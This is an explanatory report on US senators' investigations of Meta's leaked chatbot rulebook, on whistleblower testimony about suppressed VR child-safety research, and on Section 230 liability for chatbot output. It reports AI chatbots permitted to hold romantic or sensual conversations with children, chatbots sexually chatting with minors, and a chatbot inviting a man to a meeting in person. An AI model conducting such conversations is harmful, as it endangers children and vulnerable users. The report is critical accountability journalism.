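# How US senators responded to Meta's AI chatbot rules and questioned its fitness to build advanced AI

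## What did Meta's chatbot rules allow, and what did senators demand?

On August 14, 2025, the news agency Reuters reported on an internal rulebook from Meta, the US company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, that set out what its artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots could and could not say. One entry allowed the bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation. By mid-September, senators of both parties had written to Meta asking for documents, promises and, in one case, the removal of minors from its chatbots altogether. Meta had also said in 2025 that it intended to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities across most or all intellectual tasks, so how carefully it manages a chatbot for teenagers is some evidence of whether it is fit to handle far stronger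 systems.

### The leaked rules

The document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's generative AI products. Jeff Horwitz, who obtained the document, told Tech Policy Press that Meta wrote it for its own staff and for the contract moderators and model trainers who had to consult it. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The full Reuters report is available from Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

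The rules allowed a chatbot to tell a child "your youthful form is a work of art", but not to describe a child under 13 in terms that marked the child as sexually desirable. Meta lets people open accounts at 13, so the ban, as Reuters quoted it, did not cover any of the minors allowed on its platforms. The rules also allowed chatbots to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or a false story about a living person if it carried a disclaimer saying it was false. The drafters added that the outputs they listed as acceptable were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

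Meta confirmed that the document was real. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. It did so in early August, after Reuters had sent its questions but before it published. Stone conceded that Meta had been inconsistent in enforcing its ban on such conversations with minors. He also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. The company declined to release the updated text, so outsiders could not check the correction.

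"Erroneous" could mean either that someone put a bad example into an otherwise sound manual, or that Meta approved something and regretted it once a reporter called. The list of approvers makes the first reading less likely, although a lawyer who signs off on 200 pages may well not have weighed every line. Only the drafting history would show which reading is right, and senators demanded that history.

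### Warnings before the leak

Earlier correspondence makes it even harder to see Meta's chatbot rules as an innocent mistake. Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on September 27, 2023, when the company was reportedly planning chatbots to attract and keep younger users. Markey (2023) urged him to "pause the release of any AI chatbots" until Meta understood their effects on young people. Meta's reply rejected a complete pause, according to iHeart's *Markey Urging Against Meta Chatbots For Minors* (2025). Markey said the company ignored his question about whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users.

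In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had held sexually explicit conversations with users, including minors, often in the voices of celebrities and fictional characters. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg on April 29, telling Meta to stop deploying any chatbot capable of sexual or romantic conversation with minors and asking for documents by May 13 showing how the company had made its decisions. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, sponsor the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would give online platforms a duty of care towards minors, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

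That request covered the Content Risk Standards. Hawley and Markey were still asking for the document in August and September, which suggests that Meta had not handed it over. Meta had more than three months' notice that senators objected to this kind of conversation, but it kept the passages in the rulebook until Reuters asked about them.

### Hawley's letter of August 15

On the day the story appeared, Hawley complained that Meta had retracted the passages "only after Meta got CAUGHT". Reuters reported that day that Blackburn also backed an investigation and pointed to the need for KOSA. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, began gathering signatures for a joint letter, which went out five days later.

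In his own letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) announced that the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which he chairs, would investigate two questions. One was whether Meta's generative AI products "enable exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms to children". The other was whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He wanted to know who had approved the policies, how long they had been in force and what Meta had done to stop the conduct, and he asked for five groups of documents by September 19:

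1. Every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the Content Risk Standards, with regional variants and the policies that came before and after.
2. A list of the products and models under the standards, along with enforcement manuals, known gaps, age controls, and records of what Meta does when it does not know a user's age.
3. Safety reviews, incident logs and red-team reports (the results of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) that mention minors, romantic role-play, self-harm, medical advice or meetings in person, plus anything prepared for senior leadership on these risks.
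4. Drafts, talking points and statements about the safety of minors and the limits on medical advice, whether meant for users, advertisers, app stores, regulators or Congress.
5. Records of who decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when and why, and what then changed in the products.

The mention of in-person meetings comes from a second Reuters story of August 14, about a retired man who died while travelling to New York at a Meta chatbot's invitation. Dawn (2025) reported that Meta declined to comment on the letter.

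Although Hawley was inquiring into who approved the rules, he did not explicitly request records of the decision to include the passages that were later removed. The fifth group on his list covers their removal, but he would have had to reconstruct the decision to include them from the drafts in the first group.

He also ordered Meta to immediately preserve all relevant material, including email, Messenger and Slack messages, texts, and anything on personal devices that employees used for work. That order carries more weight than the deadline because federal criminal law forbids lying to a congressional investigation or destroying records to obstruct one, whether or not anyone has issued a subpoena. A letter from a subcommittee chair is a document request, and a company that answers late, partly, or never does not break the law by that alone. It risks mostly bad publicity. Compelling a company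 to respond requires a subpoena. Senate rules let committees and subcommittees issue one, but on the Judiciary Committee the chair normally needs the agreement of the senior member of the other party or a committee vote. A company that defies a subpoena risks a contempt finding or a lawsuit.

Hawley's staff put the accusation more strongly than he did. The headline of his office's press release, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), accuses Meta of "Training its AI Chatbots to Target Children with 'Sensual' Conversation". In the letter printed beneath it, Hawley wrote only that the rules "would allow" such exchanges. The leaked text supports the letter. It allowed trainers to mark a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, but it does not show that Meta instructed anyone to produce such replies or to seek out children for them. "Training" is easier to defend than "target", because contractors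 did use the standards in training, and a model that is never corrected for a kind of reply may keep giving it. Nothing in the passages that Reuters published supports "target". Hawley's letter also makes a smaller mistake by combining two separate examples from the rules into one remark about an eight-year-old.

### What the other senators wanted

Eight Democrats and two Republicans (Katie Britt of Alabama and Hawley) signed the August 19 letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025). They put eleven questions to Zuckerberg and gave him until September 1 to answer. In four of them, they asked whether Meta would commit to ensuring that its chatbots did not attempt romantic relationships with children, making it clearer to children that the personas are not human, keeping targeted advertising away from under-18s, and spending more on research into children's cognitive and emotional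 development. They also asked how long a minor should spend with a chatbot, what Meta does when a child seems at risk of self-harm, and which individuals or teams had to approve the original policies on users under 18, a point Hawley's list covered only indirectly.

The senators attributed the rules to commercial motives. They cited Reuters' reporting that Meta's leaders had grown impatient with product managers for "moving too cautiously" and for safety measures that made the bots "boring". They asked how work on safety related to time to market, and wrote that children's wellbeing should not be sacrificed "in the race for AI development". Meta repeated to the press what it had told Reuters. A spokesperson told Chalfant (2025), in *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, that the company had removed "erroneous" notes and that its policies prohibited content that sexualises children.

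On September 8, Markey (2025) asked Meta to bar minors from its chatbots until it could "adequately demonstrate" that the bots would not endanger children's privacy and safety. He went further than Hawley, who was looking for evidence of wrongdoing, and Schatz's group, which wanted better conduct, by putting the burden of proof on Meta.

Markey argued that because Meta had not answered his 2023 question about research, it was either hiding its results or doing no research, and he thought both damning. A better point is that the standards contain many hypothetical conversations with children, whom Meta supposedly keeps off its platforms, so the people who wrote the standards evidently expected children to be there. Markey also recalled that Meta had confirmed in 2023 that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations, and he cited this alongside Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that people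 without a therapist would have an AI instead. He asked for a copy of the standards, an account of how Meta had approved them, and answers by September 29.

Markey overstated one point when he wrote that Meta had not revised the guidelines until Reuters made them public. Meta had revised them a little earlier, but only after receiving the reporter's questions.

### The course of the inquiry

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 16, a week after two former Meta researchers had told another Judiciary subcommittee about the company's child-safety research. Three parents testified about harm to their children, alongside psychologists and AI safety experts. Zuckerberg had declined to appear, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025). "These companies cannot be trusted with this power," Hawley said in closing. That remark comes closest, of all the senators' statements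 about chatbots that month, to a verdict on Meta's fitness to build advanced AI, but he was speaking of the industry. The testimony his office publicised came from a mother whose son had used Character.AI, a companion app that Meta does not own.

Two days later he widened the inquiry. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) names five recipients: Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. All five received the same text, so its statement that "your company's products are responsible" for grave harm to children is not a finding about Meta in particular. In the annex to Meta's copy, Hawley (2025) made fourteen requests, due on October 17. Most concerned the product's effects, whereas the August letter had concerned a document. He asked whether anyone had suppressed, delayed or discontinued studies of how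 chatbots affect children. He asked which features Meta had designed to hold users' attention, how it had weighed them against safety, and how many hours under-18s spent on the platform by day and by night. He also asked how many people had registered with a birth date that made them under 13 and, within the hour, changed it to one that made them over 13.

Business Insider reported that Meta missed the original September 19 deadline and later delivered a first batch of documents. Hawley kept pressing Zuckerberg to appear in person, writing on X on October 14 that he "should come to Capitol Hill" and explain the tighter content limits Instagram had announced for teenagers (Clifford, 2025, *Meta’s Zuckerberg Must Explain App Changes, Senator Hawley Says*). Later that month, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

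Less is documented after that. On March 11, 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained to Zuckerberg that Meta had "failed to fully and completely answer" their oversight requests, and revealed that whistleblowers had given them a list of titles of internal documents. The complaint carried some weight because Charles Grassley chairs the full Judiciary Committee. But the five letters it names deal with advertising to teenagers, virtual reality, China and whistleblowers. They do not include Hawley's chatbot letter of August 15, so the complaint does not prove that Meta stonewalled that request.

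On July 16, 2026, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again about Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive who had testified against the company. His subcommittee was still investigating whether Meta had made false statements to Congress and what it knew about "grave harms" to children, according to his office's *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026). He did not mention chatbots. Eleven months on, he was still making requests by letter, and he set a new deadline of August 14.

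As of December 2026, there is no public sign that Hawley subpoenaed Meta over the chatbot rules, and there are no published findings on either question he set out to investigate.

### Court filings and Meta's changes

A state court case revealed more about who approved what. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta over sexual material and propositions reaching children on Facebook and Instagram. A lawsuit gives the plaintiff a legal right to the other side's documents, which a senator's letter does not. Meta's lawyers tried to keep testimony about chatbots out of the trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). On January 26, 2026, a filing with internal emails and messages became public. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, describes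 them.

On this evidence, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that portrayed minors, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship". In March one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI team's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The two also discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s could use. This is closer to the charge in Hawley's headline than anything in the leaked rules.

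None of the cited documents is by Zuckerberg, so the evidence of his views is second-hand. According to another message, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage personas for romance. Stone cited this message in accusing the state of cherry-picking. The decisions also concern who could use the companions and what parents could switch off. Nothing in Reuters' account of the filing shows that Zuckerberg approved or read the Content Risk Standards. The known approvers of that document are still the departments and chief ethicist it lists.

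New Mexico later asked the court for a child safety monitor, at Meta's expense, to oversee the company for at least five years, Fortune (2026) reported. Other states settled. In August, Meta announced terms with 51 attorneys general in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The deal was worth $17 billion, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. By November, nearly all the state attorneys general were urging Congress to pass further protections for minors. In September, the House and Senate had competing bills and still disagreed over a duty of care, the central idea of KOSA, according to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026).

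On October 17, 2025, the day Hawley's second set of documents were due, Meta promised parental controls for its AI characters. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with the characters, block particular characters and see the topics of conversation (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). They said teenagers could already chat with only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as sport and education but not romance.

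On January 23, 2026, before those controls had arrived, Meta announced in a note added to the same post that it was pausing teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The pause would also apply to users who said they were adults but whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers. Oreskovic (2026) covered the change in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, days before the New Mexico trial. Meta gave the new version as its reason and mentioned neither the trial nor the Senate. As of July 2026, Meta had not updated the post to say that teenagers could use the characters again.

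The pause gave Markey about half of what he had asked for, because teenagers lost the characters but kept Meta's general AI assistant, which is also a chatbot. Meta has since added supervision of the assistant instead of restricting it. In July 2026 it said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it began letting parents see the topics their children raise in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

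## What did former Meta researchers tell the Senate about child safety?

On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had blocked, edited and erased research on harm to children in virtual reality (VR). They said little about chatbots, but their testimony bears on the chatbot safety reviews and incident logs that Hawley had requested from Meta the month before. Such records will understate the danger if lawyers decide what staff may study and write down.

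### The witnesses

Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. He first studied fraud and personal safety on Facebook Marketplace. In early 2022 he moved to Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's VR headsets, to lead its research on user safety. Cayce Savage, who has a graduate degree in experimental psychology, worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young VR users from 2022. Meta bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, and *Statement of Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) says that for the next eight years nobody at the company had the job of finding out whether its VR software was safe for children.

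The researchers were among six current and former employees who sent a disclosure to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), a statement from Whistleblower Aid, which represents the six. The Washington Post published their allegations on September 8. In PhilSTAR Life's summary of the story, *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the six said that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research.

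They supplied sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. The published hearing record contains only one declaration, so outsiders know most of the documents through quotes from senators and reporters. Sattizahn may also have a grievance, because Meta fired him. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Hidden Harms* (2026), Grassley says the firing came six months after Sattizahn warned his managers that Meta was violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). That law requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. But some of the six still worked at Meta when they came forward, so a grudge over lost jobs cannot explain the whole disclosure.

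### How lawyers controlled the research

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, disclosed internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. Both witnesses said Meta responded by tightening control over its researchers. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) calls the new system a "funnel of manipulation" in which lawyers could step in at every stage of a study.

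Meta's control over research on sensitive subjects began at the planning stage, when researchers had to clear their proposals with an assigned lawyer, who could rule out topics, methods and individual questions. Savage said Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children experienced in VR. It also never let her do research with children under 13, although it was then preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, an effort called Project Salsa. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) named an internal "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of work on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking.

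Sattizahn testified that in nearly every study he ran, lawyers required outside contractors to collect the data, and told him this was so the contractors could erase anything "too sensitive". Lawyers sometimes watched the sessions and could halt them. After a researcher wrote a report, lawyers cut lines and slides from it and limited who could read it. Meta's researchers had to delete participants' raw data within 90 days, so cutting a slide could remove the last record of a finding.

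After one survey found that VR had distressed users, especially women, a lawyer told Sattizahn to drop every question about emotion and psychological wellbeing from later surveys. In his written answers after the hearing, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalls objecting and the lawyer replying, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

Meta disputes this picture. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) quotes the company's statements to the Post that its lawyers offered advice, that research leaders chose the studies, and that lawyers never edited results. Sattizahn says lawyers edited the results in almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosure. The two accounts cannot both be true, and saved versions of a few reports would probably show whether lawyers changed the results.

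Blumenthal read out messages, published by the Post, in which a lawyer advised a researcher to phrase a question so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". Meta replied that the lawyer was keeping the study to its approved aim, which did not include that age group. That could explain the advice in one study, but it leaves open how Meta was supposed to learn about younger children when its lead researcher on young VR users was not allowed to study them either.

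### The German family

Meta's headsets went back on sale in Germany in late 2022 after two years off the market over privacy concerns, and Sattizahn's team went there to study their safety. Nobody told him why, but he assumed Meta wanted a study on file showing that the product was safe.

The team visited a mother and her son at home. The boy said that strangers in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, whom Sattizahn remembered as eight or nine, and asked him for nude photographs. According to Sattizahn, Meta tried to stop the questioning, but the horrified mother urged her son to go on. Afterwards the researchers were ordered to delete their notes and recordings. heise online's *VR risks for children*, citing the Post, says their supervisor gave the order.

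Meta neither confirmed nor denied this, but told the Post that any such deletion would have been meant to comply with COPPA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It said companies must delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Both witnesses answered that the team had interviewed the mother, not the child, had her consent, and had gathered nothing that identified him.

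Their argument is strong on COPPA, which covers data that online services collect from children. It is weaker on the GDPR, which protects information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it. A recording of a family talking at home about the youngest son may well identify him, so Meta could have had a lawful reason to delete the tape. But neither law would have prevented Meta from keeping an anonymous note that a child under ten had encountered sexual demands in its product. Sattizahn says the team never discussed the matter again.

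In his written statement, he said the German research found "underage children" facing such demands. The case he described at the hearing involved one child, so it provides evidence of how Meta handled a bad finding but little evidence of how common the abuse was.

### Project Horton

Savage proposed a study, Project Horton, of how Meta could find out its users' real ages. The name came from Dr. Seuss, because so many of the users were small children. Meta relied mostly on the birth date a user typed in, and its own research showed that young people often lied about it. The study would have examined other signals a headset can pick up, such as the wearer's height or the distance between their pupils, and which of these users would accept. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million. It was then cancelled, and Savage said she never got an explanation.

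She told the hearing that, to her knowledge, only Zuckerberg could have overruled the technology chief. Sattizahn said the same, citing what managers had told him, in a sworn declaration of September 26, 2025, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published with the transcript. This is an inference about who had the authority, and neither witness produced an order from Zuckerberg. The declaration also slightly weakens the inference, because it describes another safety study, on showing Instagram videos inside VR, that two research managers cancelled in April 2024 after every team involved had backed it. Managers below Zuckerberg could evidently stop research that was ready to begin, though Sattizahn doesn't mention the technology chief approving that study.

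Meta told the Post that research leaders in Reality Labs dropped Horton because the company was already developing parental controls and planned to ask headset users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answers that Meta released the parental controls before it approved the study, so they were no reason to cancel it. Asking for birth dates again would also have repeated the method Horton was meant to improve on.

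COPPA's duties apply when a company knows that a user is under 13. Her own explanation is that better age data would have forced Meta to remove many accounts, which would have cut the usage figures it reports to investors. Sattizahn says that a research director told him the same.

### What the numbers measure

Senators and witnesses used survey results, recollections and personal impressions almost interchangeably.

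| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | VR users reporting any harm in the past three weeks | Internal survey, in the written statement of Sattizahn |
| 1 in 10 | VR users reporting severe harm | Senator Alex Padilla's description of a January 2023 survey, which Sattizahn accepted |
| 36% | Users reporting unwanted sexual advances "every time" or "often" | Senator Amy Klobuchar's description of results Sattizahn had supplied |
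| 10–20% | Users meeting groping or sexual solicitation in VR | Sattizahn's memory |
| 2–10% | Use of parental controls in VR | Sattizahn's memory of his own research |
| 2% | Parents who had turned on Instagram's controls | Internal survey, quoted by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn |
| 0.5% | Instagram teen accounts with parental controls on | Internal data, in Sattizahn's September declaration |
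| Over 80% | Underage users in one virtual room | One employee's estimate, quoted by Klobuchar |

Padilla said that "nearly half" of VR users in the January 2023 survey had experienced harm, which is consistent with Sattizahn's figure of 44%. Much of that harm was mild, with 39% of users reporting rudeness, but 17% reported racism and 14% reported physical sexual advances, meaning unwanted contact between virtual bodies. More women than men reported verbal sexual advances (23% compared with 9%). Padilla said the survey included minors, but Sattizahn's statement doesn't give separate results for them or the number of people surveyed, so it can't show how many children were harmed.

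The source of Padilla's "1 in 10" figure is less clear. He gave racism as an example of severe harm, but racism alone reaches 17% in the written statement, so the two figures must use different definitions or come from different studies.

The 36% figure is even less reliable. If 14% of users reported a physical advance in three weeks, it is hard to see how 36% of the same people could be meeting sexual advances often or every time. The question may have gone only to people who had already reported harassment. When Klobuchar asked Sattizahn about the figure, he did not vouch for it, though he confirmed that Meta had stopped tracking such advances. She then asked how common they were, and he said 10 to 20% but that he would have to check.

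Blackburn held up a headset box and said that only 2% of parents used the headset's parental controls. Her letter a week later attributed that figure to Instagram. The mistake matters little because hardly any parents used the controls on either product.

Hawley asked what proportion of minors met sexual content or abuse in VR. In her most quoted answer, Savage guessed that "any child" in a social space there would come across something very inappropriate. She based this on her own visits, where she judged from their voices that most of the people she met were under 13. She was more careful in her written statement, saying that she could not give a percentage because Meta would not allow the research. If so, Meta cannot fairly fault her for lacking a better figure. The senators cite an internal document that supports her on ages, which found that 57.5% of teenagers on Meta's Quest headsets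 lied about theirs.

### Hawley's charge against Zuckerberg

Hawley displayed two remarks that Zuckerberg had made to the Judiciary Committee on January 31, 2024. In the first, Zuckerberg said, "We don't allow people under the age of 13 on our service", and added that "if we find them, we remove them". In the other, he said, "We don't want users under the age of 13." Hawley concluded that Zuckerberg had "deliberately misled and lied to the American people".

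He reached that conclusion by paraphrasing Zuckerberg as having said that under-13s were "not on our platform". Zuckerberg had described a rule and what Meta does if it catches someone breaking it, and both can be true of a service full of children if the company avoids looking for them. Sattizahn said that "if" was "doing a lot of work" in Zuckerberg's sentence, and called it "a lie by avoidance". That is a good argument that the testimony was misleading, but a false-statement case would require a statement Zuckerberg knew was untrue.

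Hawley did not raise a simpler objection, that Meta had announced in 2023 that it would open its headsets to children aged 10 to 12 with a parent's approval. If "our service" included VR, Zuckerberg's denial was wrong regardless of what Meta did about finding children. But if he meant only Facebook and Instagram, most of what the two researchers said about headsets does not contradict him.

There is little evidence of what Zuckerberg knew. Sattizahn said that Zuckerberg "would have to be" aware of young children in VR, and Savage said he could be unaware only if he had never used his own headset. Both also said that Zuckerberg's name stopped appearing in internal safety reviews after 2021, and that managers said this was to avoid leaving a trail. If true, that would explain the lack of documents, but it can't substitute for them as evidence of what he knew.

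Zuckerberg also testified at the 2024 hearing that Meta does not instruct teams to focus on engagement, meaning how much time users spend on a product and how active they are on it. This claim looks easier to challenge. Blackburn asked the witnesses about it in writing, and both called it false. Both said the same research director had passed on Zuckerberg's order to pursue engagement, which Savage says applied to "every team". Their evidence is second-hand, but the director could confirm or deny it under oath.

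### Meta's defence

Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She said Meta had no blanket ban on research about under-13s and had added protections for young users, including parental supervision and default settings that let teenagers communicate only with people they know. Her colleague Andy Stone said Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and wellbeing in VR since 2022.

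The witnesses replied that they had never alleged a blanket ban or a total absence of research. Sattizahn said the six whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they were describing. Savage pointed out that an approved study may never take place, as happened with Horton. When Hawley asked why Meta would study harm at all if it meant to hide the results, Sattizahn said the company needed a paper trail.

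The count of 180 does not rebut the accusation about what lawyers removed. It does weaken the strongest version of the charge, that Meta wanted to know nothing, as does the 44% survey, which Meta conducted itself and Sattizahn was able to report. Savage conceded that Meta had added some useful features, though she thought they were late and inadequate.

Meta told the Post that its headsets were only for people aged 13 and over and that the box made this clear, but Savage quotes small print on the bottom of the box that reads "Meta accounts for 10+".

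### What the witnesses said about chatbots

Three senators raised the leaked chatbot rules. Both witnesses told Hawley that the rules did not surprise them and that they would not trust Meta's promise to do better. Sattizahn had already told Blackburn that he had never worked on Meta's AI chatbot team. When Klobuchar asked him whether Meta was doing more to protect children in AI than in VR, he replied, "To my knowledge, no."

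In these answers, two experienced insiders gave senators their opinions of their former employer but did not describe how Meta built or tested its chatbots. Savage called the company's handling of VR "emblematic" of all its products, and the case for applying her testimony to AI depends on that claim. Sattizahn had at least seen similar behaviour in more than one division. He described managers on Marketplace rejecting safety measures that might reduce engagement, years before he worked on headsets.

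### The senators' follow-up

Blumenthal and Blackburn invited Meta to appear and contest the testimony. A week later, five Republicans and five Democrats signed the letter to Zuckerberg, dated September 16. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) announced it the next day. The senators requested Meta's research on harm to young people, under-13s and parental controls, along with every proposal about minors that had gone through the Social Issues Protocol and the reasons for any rejection. They also asked whether Instagram had automatically closed users' reports of child exploitation, as an internal post suggested. Answers were due by October 15.

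In the last of their seven requests, which covered chatbots, the senators asked for all of Meta's research on harm to minors from its AI tools. The whistleblowers had supplied a document showing that by December 2023 Meta had surveyed parents about children's use of generative AI, and that parents wanted more safeguards because they worried about inappropriate content. None of the requests mentions earlier drafts of research reports, the records most likely to show whether lawyers edited the findings.

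Meta has not published a reply, and Grassley and colleagues listed the letter in their March 2026 complaint. Grassley wrote again later in 2026 about alleged retaliation against whistleblowers, as the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*. He set a deadline of August 5 and was by then still asking for a complete answer to a letter he had sent in April 2025.

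## Can Meta be held liable for what its chatbots say?

Senators can embarrass Meta with letters and hearings, but only a court can order it to compensate a family for harm a chatbot did to a child. On August 14, 2025, the day Reuters published the leaked rules, Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, told Reuters that Section 230 should not protect companies' chatbots and that Meta should be held responsible for any harm they cause. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, generally shields online services from liability for content that someone else supplies. Wyden is probably right that it does not cover chatbots, but no court is known to have ruled on this in a case about a Meta chatbot. Even if Section 230 did not apply, a family would still have to prove that Meta had acted unlawfully.

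Wyden's opinion matters because he wrote the law with Chris Cox, then a Republican congressman from California. In February 2026, at an event for the law's thirtieth anniversary, Wyden repeated that it should not protect AI companies "over claims about the content they generate", according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026). Cox agrees, as Reason has reported. However, courts interpret the words Congress passed and give little weight to an author's comments decades later, so Wyden's view will help a family only as far as the wording supports it.

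### The same message from a user and from a chatbot

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. To use this defence, Meta must show that it runs an online service, that the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that someone else provided it.

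Suppose an adult sends a 13-year-old a sexual message on Instagram. The adult wrote it and Meta only carried it, so Section 230 blocks a claim that blames Meta for publishing it. The family can sue the sender, and may also be able to sue Meta over its own conduct, such as designing Instagram so that strangers can easily reach children. Thousands of pending lawsuits are over the design of social media. In August 2026 Meta and TikTok failed to get the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw them out early. The judges held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026).

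If a Meta chatbot writes the same words to the same child, there is no adult sender to sue. Meta's own system composed the message, so on Wyden's reading there is no "other" provider and the defence fails. In a similar comparison, Lawfare treats users' posts on X as a standard case for immunity but calls the case of posts by X's own chatbot, Grok, "more complex".

### Whose words are they?

The question is complicated because a chatbot normally writes in reply to a user, and it learned to write from text by millions of other people. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes a commentator who argued on these grounds that ChatGPT was "entirely driven by third-party input". On that view, a chatbot resembles a search engine. Courts have held that Section 230 covers the snippets Google shows in its results, even when Google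 shortens them, and two trial courts extended it to the search terms an engine suggests as someone types.

But unlike a search snippet, which repeats words from an existing website, a chatbot flirting with a teenager writes new sentences. The definition also includes the words "in part", so Meta can be a provider even if a user's prompt makes the user one too. Many courts ask whether the company "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful. In a well-known case, the Ninth Circuit held that Roommates.com lost protection for search tools it had built to filter people by sex and by whether they had children, but kept it for an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted. If a child types "hello" and gets a sexual reply, the child has contributed nothing to what is wrong with the reply.

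The answer depends on the product. Scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service place generative AI on a spectrum from systems that retrieve existing text to systems that create it, with retrieval systems more likely to be protected from liability. A companion that plays a girlfriend is near the creation end, while Meta's general assistant is nearer the retrieval end when it quotes a web page. Characters built by users are harder to place, because a user who writes a sexual persona has clearly helped shape what it says, but Meta's model still writes each reply.

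Meta could also argue that its model is a neutral tool that works the same way whether it produces a recipe or a sexual advance. The leaked standards would make that argument harder to make, because they show that Meta considered this kind of content and made a choice about it.

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, makes a more persuasive case for some protection. At the February event she pointed out that AI also ranks and sorts posts, and edits them without changing their meaning, functions that Section 230 has traditionally covered. A blanket rule that Section 230 never applies to generative AI could remove that protection. This is a good reason to draft any exclusion narrowly, but it doesn't help a company whose chatbot wrote the offending message. Courts already seem able to distinguish moderating users' posts from writing new messages. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe,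 Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey of the cases, describes a 2024 ruling that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts.

Some companies rely on the First Amendment instead, arguing that a chatbot's output is speech that the government cannot punish and that users have a right to receive. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, but companies will probably raise it again. US law gives little protection to sexual solicitation of children, but much of what Meta's rules allowed was romantic rather than explicit, which a court might find harder to classify.

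The remaining worry is that small developers need Section 230 to end weak cases early and cheaply. Without it, legal fees could bankrupt a startup even if it won. Wyden said in February that he and Cox had written the law for "the little guys", since big companies could look after themselves, yet he does not want to extend it to AI startups. That is a real drawback of his position, but it doesn't justify protecting Meta, and Congress could treat small firms differently.

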